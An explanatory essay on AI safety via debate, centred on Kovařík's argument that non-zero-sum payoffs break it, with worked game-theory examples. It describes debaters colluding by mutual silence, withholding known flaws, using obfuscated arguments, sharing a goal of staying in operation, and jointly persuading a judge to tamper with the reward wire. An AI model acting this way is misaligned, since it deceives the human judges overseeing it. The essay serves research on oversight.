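# Kovařík's "AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate" and the limits of debate

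## What is AI safety via debate, and why are its payoffs zero-sum?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the debater that the judge thinks argued better gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They made the payoffs zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Vojtěch Kovařík, who had worked on the theory of debate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that zero-sum payoffs are critical to making debate work.

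### Answers that only look good

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. For example, a person who could not steer the joints of a simulated robot can still recognise a good backflip, so their judgments can serve as the robot's reward. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where this approach fails because people can neither do the task nor tell whether it has been done well. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an AI system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect the same difficulty across a wide range of tasks if AI systems match or exceed human abilities.

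Kovařík's post describes a powerful optimiser that earns 1 when its user likes an answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody has a definition of "actually good" precise enough to train on, so the optimiser learns to give answers that seem good. Some of those answers will have disastrous consequences when somebody acts on them. The user is like a patient who grades treatment plans by how sensible they sound and has no way of suspecting that two of the drugs may be dangerous in combination.

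But if a second doctor points to those two drugs, the patient can look up the warning in a minute. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* bases the case for a second AI system on the fact that some flaws are too hard for a person to find but easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out.

### How a debate runs

In its simplest version the 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
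2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training pushes each debater to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both debaters can be copies of one system, which then improves by playing against itself, much as Go programs have. As the system gets better, its opponent also becomes harder to beat. Because human attention is limited, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates.

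Once training is over, the user can stop after step 2 and take the answer. The arguments matter mainly for their effect on the answers during training, because a debater that expects its opponent to expose a bad answer has a reason to open with a better one.

The paper's running example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of passports but can immediately see that the point is decisive if true. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

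Alice and Bob never list everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, temperatures and the time of year. They follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient counterargument to Alaska. This rule suits a trained debater, which should have opened with its best answer, though it is odd for a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other.

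The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

### How far a weak judge could reach

The paper supports the central claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such an algorithm can solve problems in the class P on its own. If it is given a proposed solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. For example, filling in a big sudoku may take very long, but checking a completed grid is quick. Irving and colleagues compare NP to ordinary training on human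 approval, where one system proposes an answer and the human judges it directly.

Debate adds an opponent, Bob. When each side makes one statement, Alice wins if there is a statement *x* that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob's reply *y* is. Each further exchange adds another layer of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same weak judge can decide every problem in PSPACE when both sides play optimally. PSPACE is the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

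Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number for primality. Alice must also say how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob identifies a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's original total is true, Bob has no winning reply. The procedure depends on Bob wanting to identify the false count, which he does because it wins him the debate.

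Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge makes no errors, whereas a human judge may misjudge a debate because they are tired or attached to an opinion.

Their one machine experiment was small and used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Each named its digit in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar could change its answer during play, accuracy reached only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters knew something that the judge did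 not, which stands in for the harder case where they reason better than the judge.

Researchers have since moved to debates in natural language. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges correct their judgments, while its effects on weaker language models as judges ranged from significant improvements to losses of accuracy. People most need debate for "fuzzy" tasks, whose results can't be scored automatically, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training language models through debate with feedback from another model, still lists these tasks as future work.

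### Zero-sum payoffs

In the debate proposal, debaters choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. Neither has to defend a falsehood, although the MNIST experiment did assign the sides. The debaters compete for the judge's verdict, and neither earns a reward for fooling the judge as such. Irving and colleagues hope that training will settle into a state where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details that the other has missed.

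A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs, *u*₁ and *u*₂, add up to zero whatever the players do (*u*₁ = −*u*₂). If a debate gives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half each for a draw, the payoffs always add up to 1. Subtracting one half from every payoff makes the total zero without changing anyone's incentives, so this debate counts as zero-sum too. The same is true of any debate in which the debaters cannot change the total payoff.

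In a non-zero-sum game, some outcomes are better for the players as a group than others. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Brilliant's *Game Theory*, Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. If both cooperate, each spends one year in jail, and if both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Their combined jail time is therefore two, three or four years, depending on what they choose.

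The same game illustrates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If Bob defects, Alice serves two years by defecting and three by cooperating, so she defects. The same is true for Bob if Alice defects. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

A numerical example from Roth's *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (2026) illustrates the value of a game. Two candidates in an election each pick a campaign theme. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the payoff to the candidate who chooses the row, and the other candidate gets the negative of it.

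| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | 3 | −1 |
| **Society** | −2 | 1 |

If the row candidate always talked about the economy, the column candidate would always talk about tax cuts, and the row candidate would lose 1 each time. The row candidate does better by choosing at random. Picking the economy with probability 3/7 and society with probability 4/7 gives an average payoff of 1/7 against either theme. The column candidate can hold the row candidate to 1/7 by picking morality with probability 2/7. Neither candidate can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, and 1/7 is the value of the game.

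John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a value. As Roth notes, all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore give the same payoff. In other games, different equilibria can give different payoffs. For example, two friends might want to spend an evening together but prefer different concerts. Each gets 2 for attending their own favourite together, 1 for attending the other's favourite together, and 0 for going separately. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium, but the first friend gets 2 in one case and 1 in the other, so the friends' payoffs depend on which equilibrium they settle on.

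### The debate game in formal terms

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalized the proposal as a game of this sort. In one of their examples, the question *q* is which restaurant to visit, and the world *w* includes the restaurants and the diner's tastes. The debaters know *w* and the judge does not. The debaters simultaneously pick answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then alternate arguments *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on until a stopping rule ends the exchange. The judge may run one check on the world, such as comparing two menus. Each debater then receives a utility between −1 and 1, with *u*₂ = −*u*₁. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher utility, with ties broken at random.

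The last element is the debate error, the distance between the outcome and the true answer. In the restaurant example, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. The utilities depend only on what the debaters said and what the judge's check revealed. They don't include the error, because a designer who could measure it directly would not need a debate. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always brings the error to zero. A zero-sum debate may well fail this test and end in a wrong answer.

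The zero-sum condition does make debate a game that people can analyse. Once both debaters have given their answers, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game with a single value, which measures how well *a*₁ fares against *a*₂ when both sides argue as well as possible. Choosing an answer then resembles choosing a campaign theme from the table above. With other payoffs, an answer's worth could depend on which equilibrium the debaters reached, as with the two friends. The condition also helps when the same debaters meet repeatedly. Irving and colleagues note that memory of past debates does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game, so debaters have no reason to trade favours across debates.

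The condition also gives the debaters opposing interests in whatever the judge might come to believe. Kovařík and Carey state this for a toy model, "feature debate", in which each argument reveals one true fact about the world. The debaters' answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, are numbers between 0 and 1, and debater 1 receives the distance of the judge's final belief from *a*₂ minus its distance from *a*₁. Suppose the question is how likely a bridge is to stay open through the winter, debater 1 answers 0.8, and debater 2 answers 0.3. If the judge ends at 0.6, debater 1 gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and debater 2 gets −0.1. A fact that moves the judge to 0.5 reverses the two payoffs, so the debaters cannot both gain by withholding it, and debater 2 has reason to reveal it while debater 1 has reason to look for a reply.

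The exceptions are shifts that don't change either debater's payoff. If the judge's belief moves from 0.9 to 1, beyond both answers, debater 1 gets 0.5 either way. If both debaters had answered 0.8, each would get zero whatever the judge believed. In this model, debaters aren't penalized for agreeing, but when they agree they also have no reason to correct the judge.

Irving and colleagues considered making debate less adversarial because training AI systems to be convincing sounds uncomfortably like training them to deceive. One way would be to reward both debaters when both act honestly. But the judge has no independent definition of honesty and can only reward what looks honest, so two debaters could collect the joint reward by telling lies that fit together, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

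## What does Kovařík's post argue, and does its example work?

Kovařík starts with a single powerful optimiser that is rewarded for answers its user likes, and turns it into a debate by adding incentives. He calls an optimiser used to answer questions an oracle. He asks the reader to assume that somebody has already solved the "obvious" problems with such a machine, so it won't seize control of its own reward signal or try to escape from its box, and it cares only about the reward for its answer. This sets aside many concerns, including the main worry in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, that a debater might trick the operator into running code that takes over the world.

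### From an oracle to a debate

Even a well-contained oracle is hard to grade. Suppose the user asks what to eat tonight and the oracle suggests pancakes. Pancakes are fine, but the user would like some other foods better, so it is unclear whether the answer deserves a reward of 1. Kovařík finds it much easier to compare two options than to put a value on one. He is sure that chocolate ice cream beats vanilla, but finds it weird to rate vanilla on a scale from 0 to 10. He therefore runs two copies of the optimiser and rewards the one whose answer the user prefers, so a good answer loses to an excellent one. If the user is indifferent, a coin flip decides.

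Comparing answers does not help if both have hidden flaws, so Kovařík rewards a second copy, B, for finding flaws in the answer of the first copy, A. If B finds a flaw, B gets 1 and A gets 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed. In practice a "flaw" is whatever the user takes to be one, so B could win by pointing to something harmless that looks bad. To reduce this advantage, A can reply to B's criticism, and B can respond in turn. Some flaws will still get through, either because B can't find them or because the user can't confirm them.

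Debate combines the two arrangements. A gives an answer and B attacks it. They then swap roles, and the user picks the better answer. Alternatively, both copies answer at once and then argue, much as in the 2018 game. From the outside, debate is still an oracle, since it takes a question and returns the winning answer.

Kovařík thinks the debate oracle is safer than the plain one because a copy that gives an obviously flawed answer will lose. The oracle's safety depends on the judge. If somebody in the Middle Ages had used debate to ask whether the Earth revolves around the Sun, Kovařík would not be sure whether to bet on the right answer winning.

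Kovařík's intuition is that debate is definitely safe for some questions and unsafe for others, and that nobody really knows about the rest. He would look for the largest class of questions for which there are strong reasons, ideally a proof, to believe debate is safe, and allow debate only on those.

His earlier work with Carey contains a proof of this kind for the toy model in which each argument reveals one true fact. A debate with *N* arguments per side promotes truth if the answer depends on at most *N* facts, because either debater can reveal all of them without help and its opponent can't keep the judge from the right answer. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, the guarantee disappears, and in the worst case the judge ends up as far from the truth as the scale allows. People can seldom count the relevant facts for a real question in advance, so it is hard to say how many real questions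 such a proof would cover.

### Changes to the rules and changes to the payoffs

Kovařík hopes that at least one change to the original design, OpenAI's cross-examination, will make debate strictly safer. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the problem that led them to it. In the second half of 2019 their team held debates between people about physics puzzles, and dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, although neither made the whole argument work.

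Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. This copy doesn't know which step has since come under attack. The opponent must either stick to one meaning, which exposes the faulty step, or give inconsistent answers that the other debater can show to the judge. The rule gives debaters a new way to expose flaws without changing the payoffs for winning and losing.

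Kovařík worries about two changes to the debaters' payoffs. One penalises both debaters if the debate is inconclusive, and the other rewards both if both propose a good solution. He accepts that these changes would probably make ordinary discussions between people more productive, but he thinks they would very likely break AI safety via debate. A debater would then have to weigh the benefit of exposing its opponent's flaws against the reduction in their combined reward.

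Kovařík and Carey had made the same point in 2019, in a short paragraph headed "Collusion". They warned that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain incentives to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy, and summed up the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They gave the same two payoff changes as examples. To detect misbehaviour in general, they suggested testing whether a debate had improved the judge's performance on an exam, or holding a second debate about whether a debater was arguing fairly, though the second debate might be even harder to judge than the original question.

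### Penalising an inconclusive debate

The 2020 post adds a numerical example. A debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would increase the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says that the debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but that doing so becomes counterproductive if a confused judge means both debaters lose.

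Flaws like this do come up. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters, who had little space for each argument, could not reliably explain the iceberg trick to the judge.

Kovařík does not say how likely the debater is to win if it stays silent, so his two percentages don't settle whether silence is the better choice. The following calculation is not in his post and uses assumed values. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let *w* be the debater's chance of winning if it stays silent, starting with *w* = 0.5. If the debater raises the flaw, the judge gets confused 10% of the time. Otherwise, the debater's chance of winning rises to 0.55.

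- If confusion is a draw, raising the flaw yields 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545.
- If both debaters lose, raising the flaw yields 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495.

Silence yields 0.5, so the debater should speak in the first case and stay silent in the second. The example works with these values. The opponent's payoffs show where the incentive comes from.

| | Debater | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
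| Stays silent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raises the flaw, confusion is a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| Raises the flaw, confusion means both lose | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

Under the penalty, raising the flaw cuts the total reward by a tenth. The opponent bears most of that loss, but the debater bears enough that staying silent is better for it.

The debater gains only 0.005 from silence, or one win in 200 debates, which a noisy training process might not pick up. Silence matters much more to the user, because if nobody acts on an inconclusive debate, it raises the fatally flawed proposal's chance of winning from 40.5% to 50%.

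Whether raising the flaw helps a debater also depends on its chance of winning, *w*. Under the penalty, raising the flaw yields 0.9(*w* + 0.05), which is less than *w* whenever *w* is above 0.45. A debater with an 80% chance of winning would drop to 0.765 by raising it. A debater with a 20% chance would rise to 0.225, because it has little to lose from a confused judge. So the penalty mainly discourages debaters that are level or ahead from raising the flaw. If confusion is a draw, raising the flaw helps whenever *w* is below 0.95, the point at which a five-point improvement would make victory certain.

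More generally, suppose that raising a flaw confuses the judge with probability *c* and otherwise adds *g* to the chance of winning. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, a debater does better to stay silent when *w* is above (1 − *c*)*g*/*c*. If they draw instead, the threshold rises by one half, so draws make silence less attractive but don't always rule it out. With draws and a 30% chance of confusion instead of 10%, a debater with *w* = 0.7 would get 0.675 by raising the flaw and would do better to stay silent, even though the game is zero-sum.

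The 5% could also be an unconditional gain, so that a debater who raises the flaw wins 55% of all its debates, loses 35% and confuses the judge in the remaining 10%. On this reading the example fails as Kovařík states it. If an inconclusive debate counts as an ordinary loss for both debaters, raising the flaw yields 0.55 and silence only 0.5. Silence is the better choice only if an inconclusive debate carries an extra penalty worth more than half a win. With an extra penalty of *p*, raising the flaw yields 0.55 − 0.1*p*, which is below 0.5 only if *p* is greater than 0.5.

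A designer who badly wanted to avoid confused judges might choose a penalty that large, so the warning holds on both readings. On the unconditional reading, however, it applies only to harsh penalties.

Designers can also discourage muddled debates without giving up zero-sum payoffs. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't counter with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds hard to weigh against it. One of them still wins and the other loses. But the judge has to reject some pleas of ignorance, because debate is useless if they always succeed.

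Irving and colleagues also considered how to stop a losing debater from taking a chance on misleading arguments. The judge could give Alice any score *a* between −1 and 1, and Bob would get −*a*. A move that made the result less predictable but lowered Alice's average score would then leave her worse off. The judge has to do more than name a winner, but the scores still add up to zero.

### Rewarding both debaters for good answers

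Kovařík gives no worked example for the joint reward, but a small game can show its effect. Suppose Alice's and Bob's answers each have a hidden flaw, and each debater knows about the other's. They choose at the same time whether to expose the other's flaw. If only one does, that debater gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, they get one half each. If neither does, both answers look good to the judge, so each debater gets one half in a zero-sum debate, or 1 if there is a bonus for two good answers. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

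| | Bob exposes | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice exposes** | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 1 | ½, ½ (zero-sum) or 1, 1 (bonus) |

Without the bonus, Alice does better by exposing Bob's flaw, whatever he does. She gets 1 instead of one half if he stays silent, and one half instead of 0 if he exposes her flaw. The same is true for Bob, so the only Nash equilibrium is for each to expose the other's flaw.

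With the bonus, Alice gets 1 whether or not she exposes a silent Bob. Neither debater can gain by breaking the silence alone, so mutual silence becomes an equilibrium too. It also gives each of them twice as much as mutual exposure.

This equilibrium is weak because a bonus of this size gives neither debater a positive reason to stay silent. In a single debate, exposing the opponent is never worse than silence, and it is better if there is any chance that the opponent will do the same. Alice should therefore expose Bob even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that he will expose her.

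A larger bonus would supply that reason. If mutual silence gave each debater 1.2, Alice would lose 0.2 by exposing a silent Bob. With a smaller bonus, say 0.75 each, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which silence is the cooperative choice, and in a single debate both debaters expose each other.

Repeated debates make silence easier to sustain. Suppose that Alice and Bob each get a payoff of 1 when both stay silent, and that if Alice exposes Bob once, he will expose her in every later debate. Exposing him gains her nothing in the current debate and reduces her payoff from 1 to 1/2 in each later one.

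Mutual silence could be especially damaging if the judge treats agreement as evidence. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, the judge could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. The judge was to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and would therefore object to a false claim. If both debaters have a reason to let false claims pass, this rule leads the judge to accept them.

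### Silence with and without coordination

The penalty for inconclusive debates and the bonus for good answers can both lead a debater to keep quiet about a flaw, but they work differently. In Kovařík's example, a debater facing the penalty keeps quiet because staying silent is its best response. It doesn't need a promise from its opponent, or any expectation that the opponent will stay silent in return. The opponent may not even know that its own proposal has a flaw.

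In the bonus game, silence benefits a debater only if the other debater is silent too. Alice and Bob therefore need some way to coordinate, such as a history of past debates. Two copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, since copies in the same position are likely to make the same choice.

The 2019 slogan, "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", describes this mutual silence. It fits the penalty less well, although Kovařík and Carey listed both changes under collusion. As a safeguard, a designer could erase the debaters' memories between debates to make coordination harder, but a debater could still withhold a flaw because pointing it out would lower its own expected reward.

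### A rule of thumb and its scope

Kovařík suggests testing any proposed change to debate by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever humans, and being wary if the change would give them a conflict of interests. For example, if two such debaters were lawyers who both lost their fees whenever the jury failed to agree, each would hesitate to raise a difficult technical point, particularly if their own case was going well. Cross-examination passes the test because a greedy lawyer would welcome another way to catch an opponent out.

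The test can reveal a conflict without showing how much it matters. A bonus of either 0.75 or 1.2 for mutual silence would tempt a greedy debater, but in a single debate, silence is the best reply to silence only when the bonus is 1.2.

Kovařík's claim covers only debates used to help a person verify the safety of an AI system's answers. Such debates have often stayed zero-sum, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Designers who use argument for other purposes may want the payoffs he warns against, including a penalty for both AI systems if the human becomes confused. He thinks these other uses are worth pursuing as long as designers state which one they have in mind. For example, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) deliberately gives both debaters the aim of reducing uncertainty about the answer.

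He also thinks people should by default understand AI safety via debate as a way of finding flaws. He sees no good argument for choosing this type of debate if the purpose is to improve the judge's reasoning. But he calls himself "quite uncertain" about this and asks people closer to the research for their views.

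## Are zero-sum payoffs enough to make debate safe?

A designer can follow Kovařík's advice to keep the payoffs strictly zero-sum and still get an unsafe answer. The debaters may be optimizing for something other than the reward the designer set, and even if they aren't, the winning answer may be wrong.

### What the debaters want

The designer chooses the scoring rule, but training determines the debaters' goals. In the comments under Kovařík's post, a reader pointed out that "winning the debate" could refer to several physical events. Whenever a judge rewards a debater in training, a finger presses a button, the button moves, and current flows through a wire. If these events always occur together, training cannot distinguish a system that pursues one of them from a system that pursues another.

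Suppose the judge presses a button to declare debater 1 the winner. Debater 1 has learned to want a finger on the button, while debater 2 has learned to want no current in the wire under it. Throughout training, exactly one of these goals is met in each debate. But if the judge cuts the wire and then presses the button, both are met.

| | Debater 1 (wants a finger on the button) | Debater 2 (wants no current) | Total |
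|---|---|---|---|
| Judge presses the button | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge does not press it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge cuts the wire, then presses | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both debaters now have a reason to persuade the judge to cut the wire. The reader thought debate could work with either of these stand-ins for winning, as long as both debaters had learned the same one.

Opposite goals are also not enough to make debate safe if the debaters hold different beliefs. Suppose two parties make an even bet of 1 on some event. One thinks the event has a 90% chance of happening and bets on it, so it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The other thinks the chance is 10%, bets against it, and also expects +0.8. One side's gain is always the other's loss, yet both want to bet. Two debaters who disagreed about a physical constant might therefore agree to build a machine that measures it and gives one of them the win. Kovařík accepted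 the point and gave his own example. If he thinks something is chocolate, and somebody who hates him thinks it is poison, they will happily cooperate to get him to eat it.

Kovařík had been assuming that the debaters are copies of each other, which removes most of these cases because copies start with the same beliefs and the same proxy for winning. They could still diverge during a debate. He did not see how that would happen, but admitted that this was not a particularly strong argument.

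Copies are less help against a goal that both debaters share. If one copy wants to stay in operation, or wants some change in the outside world, the other probably wants it too. Let debater 1's reward be *r* and debater 2's be −*r*, and let *s* be the value that each places on how far the shared goal is met. The total of what they care about is then

(*r* + *s*) + (−*r* + *s*) = 2*s*.

The judge's scores still add up to zero, but the debaters can raise their total payoff by raising *s*. A debater that could gain 0.1 by exposing a flaw will keep quiet if exposing it would lower *s* by 0.2. Kovařík warned about this trade-off, which the designer never put into the payoffs. Another commenter thought the problem went deeper, since an AI that wanted anything at all might debate well just to survive. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater may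 be pursuing another aim even when the verdict is correct.

### Kovařík's three sub-problems

Kovařík answered that his post was about something else, and split the task of making debate work into three sub-problems.

- A: The debaters want only to be chosen as the winner, and use only words to achieve it.
- B: Given A, they compete to convince the judge that their own answer is better. They don't jointly talk the judge into rewarding both of them, and if one tries to brainwash the judge, the other can and will prevent it.
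- C: Given A and B, they convince the judge only of things that are safe and useful.

People who discuss debate often concentrate on C, and Kovařík thought that was fair. The main point of his post was that non-zero-sum payoffs break B. The wire-cutting debaters belong under A, which the post set aside. He thought A was not specific to debate, because any advanced AI system could pursue the wrong goal or affect the world by means other than its answers.

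One commenter hoped that the opponent would also help with A, because in a perfectly zero-sum game at least one debater should dislike any given strange outcome and try to block it. Kovařík replied that relying on the opponent for B and C is fine, but that a designer who relies on it for A has already made a mistake. His reply seems right, because an opponent will only block a trick that makes it worse off, and a failure of A can leave both debaters better off. *The “AI Debate” Debate* raises the worry that even when the debaters' goals conflict, an opponent may offer little protection if both are pushing the operator in dangerous directions.

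The commenter doubted that A could simply be assumed. If the box around an AI system is perfect, no human hears the debate, and if the system is weak enough to be harmless, it won't do much of anything. They concluded that debate might be safe with systems carefully designed for it, but not with arbitrary optimisers. This limits the post's argument, which starts with an arbitrary optimiser and adds a second copy.

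The commenter also said that the debaters should be about equally clever. Copies of the same AI meet this condition, but Kovařík noted that it may not be enough, because one debater could still have an easier task than the other. Some false claims may be easier to argue for than against, and some ways of manipulating a person may be easier to carry out than to prevent.

### When the truth takes too long to show

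When asked which questions he expected to be safe, Kovařík named mathematical proofs, where he trusts people's judgment. He would not trust his own judgment on how to decide the future of the universe, or even on where he should go on vacation. A plan for curing cancer might fall in between, though he would not bet all his money on it.

Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, in which each argument reveals one true feature of the world, show how a debate can fail even when the judge is careful and nobody lies. The model leaves out false claims because the opponent could point them out and the judge could check them. The judge starts with accurate odds, updates them correctly, and will hear a fixed number of arguments from each side. But the judge treats the revealed features as though nobody had chosen them to persuade.

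The model no longer guarantees a true answer if there is even one more relevant feature than a single debater can reveal. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if all four of its bolts are sound. All four are, so the true answer is 1. The judge gives each bolt an independent 50% chance of being sound, and each debater has three arguments.

A debater who answers 1 can reveal three sound bolts. Its opponent answers ½ and uses its arguments to describe the colour of the paint. One bolt remains unknown, so the judge's belief ends at ½. The debaters are scored by how close their answers are to that belief, so the truthful debater gets 0 − ½ = −½ and its opponent gets +½. Both debaters therefore do best to answer ½, although both know the bridge is safe.

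The error grows with the judge's doubts. If the judge gives each bolt a 1% chance of being sound, seeing three sound bolts leaves the judge's belief that all are sound at 0.01, and the winning answer is wrong by 0.99. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and asking whether all of them equal 1. The judge gives this a probability of zero until seeing the last feature.

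In the bridge debate, the two debaters have six arguments between them, and the judge needs four to answer the question. A helpful opponent would reveal the fourth bolt, but this one would lose by doing so. Zero-sum payoffs therefore don't always prevent a debater from withholding what the judge needs. They give one side a reason to reveal it, but that is enough only if that side can make all the necessary arguments itself.

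A question about whether the number of sound bolts is odd or even is harder still. If each bolt has a 50% chance of being sound, the judge learns nothing useful until the last bolt, so three arguments each leave the judge's belief at ½ however many bolts are sound. The error is therefore ½ every time, whereas the bridge question produces a large error only in unlucky worlds.

A debater can also use true statements to stall. Suppose it reveals that the bridge has a serious crack. The judge's belief that the bridge is safe falls to zero until the other debater uses a turn to show that engineers have reinforced the cracked section. Both the crack and the repair were unlikely, so leaving both out would have made no difference to the judge. If every such problem takes three arguments to answer, a debater with ten arguments uses nine to answer three distractions and has one left for its own case.

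Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for some of these failures by checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. A large change means the result is probably far from the truth. For instance, if the judge expects the bolts to be faulty, each new bolt can make the judge switch confidently between answers to the odd-or-even question, which gives the last speaker a large advantage. But the test would miss the failure in the four-bolt example, where the judge ends at ½ regardless of who speaks first.

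Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Three arguments for it multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two arguments against it divide them by 4 and 2. If each side has two turns, each uses its strongest arguments, and the odds end at 32/8, or 4 to 1. All the evidence would give 64/8, or 8 to 1. The judge ends at 80% instead of 89%. The error is modest because the debaters left out only the weakest argument. Kovařík and Carey also find that errors shrink steadily as debates get longer, if each further detail can change the answer by only a limited amount. They leave open which real debates have these properties.

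### When nobody can find the flaw

Some difficulties would remain even if the judge had unlimited patience, because the debaters have limits too. In the example of counting primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range had a false count. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a related case in which a debater in Bob's position can't tell where the error is.

Suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one of Alice's statements must be false. But the test does not reveal a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Bob has to pick an interval to challenge, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly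 end up challenging a true statement.

This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. The payoffs are zero-sum, so Bob gains by exposing Alice, but he loses because the rules require him to point to the flaw. The 2018 complexity analogy avoided this problem by assuming unlimited computing power, which would let Bob factor the number.

An earlier protocol avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, but this loses much of debate's efficiency. Prover-estimator debate instead changes what Bob has to do.

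1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth or falsehood goes together.
4. Alice scores if she correctly calls whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low, judged against what his new probabilities imply. Bob gets the negative of her score.
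5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

Suppose Alice offers five subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the whole argument fails while giving each subclaim an 80% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, has the human judge it, and says that Bob's 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 otherwise, so her average gain is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Her average gain can be positive only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's estimates leave out. So a debater no longer wins by making an argument that confuses both debaters.

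The paper proves two main results. An honest Alice can secure a positive reward against any Bob if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is "stable". Against any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without using vastly more computing power than she does. The computing power Bob needs in the proof rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so the number of subclaims per step has to stay small.

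Stability limits how much small errors can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fixed in advance. Suppose all five subclaims are true. If the conclusion requires all of them, the five risks can add up, so ρ has to be at least 5. If it requires only a majority, three subclaims have to fail together, so ρ can be as low as 5/3.

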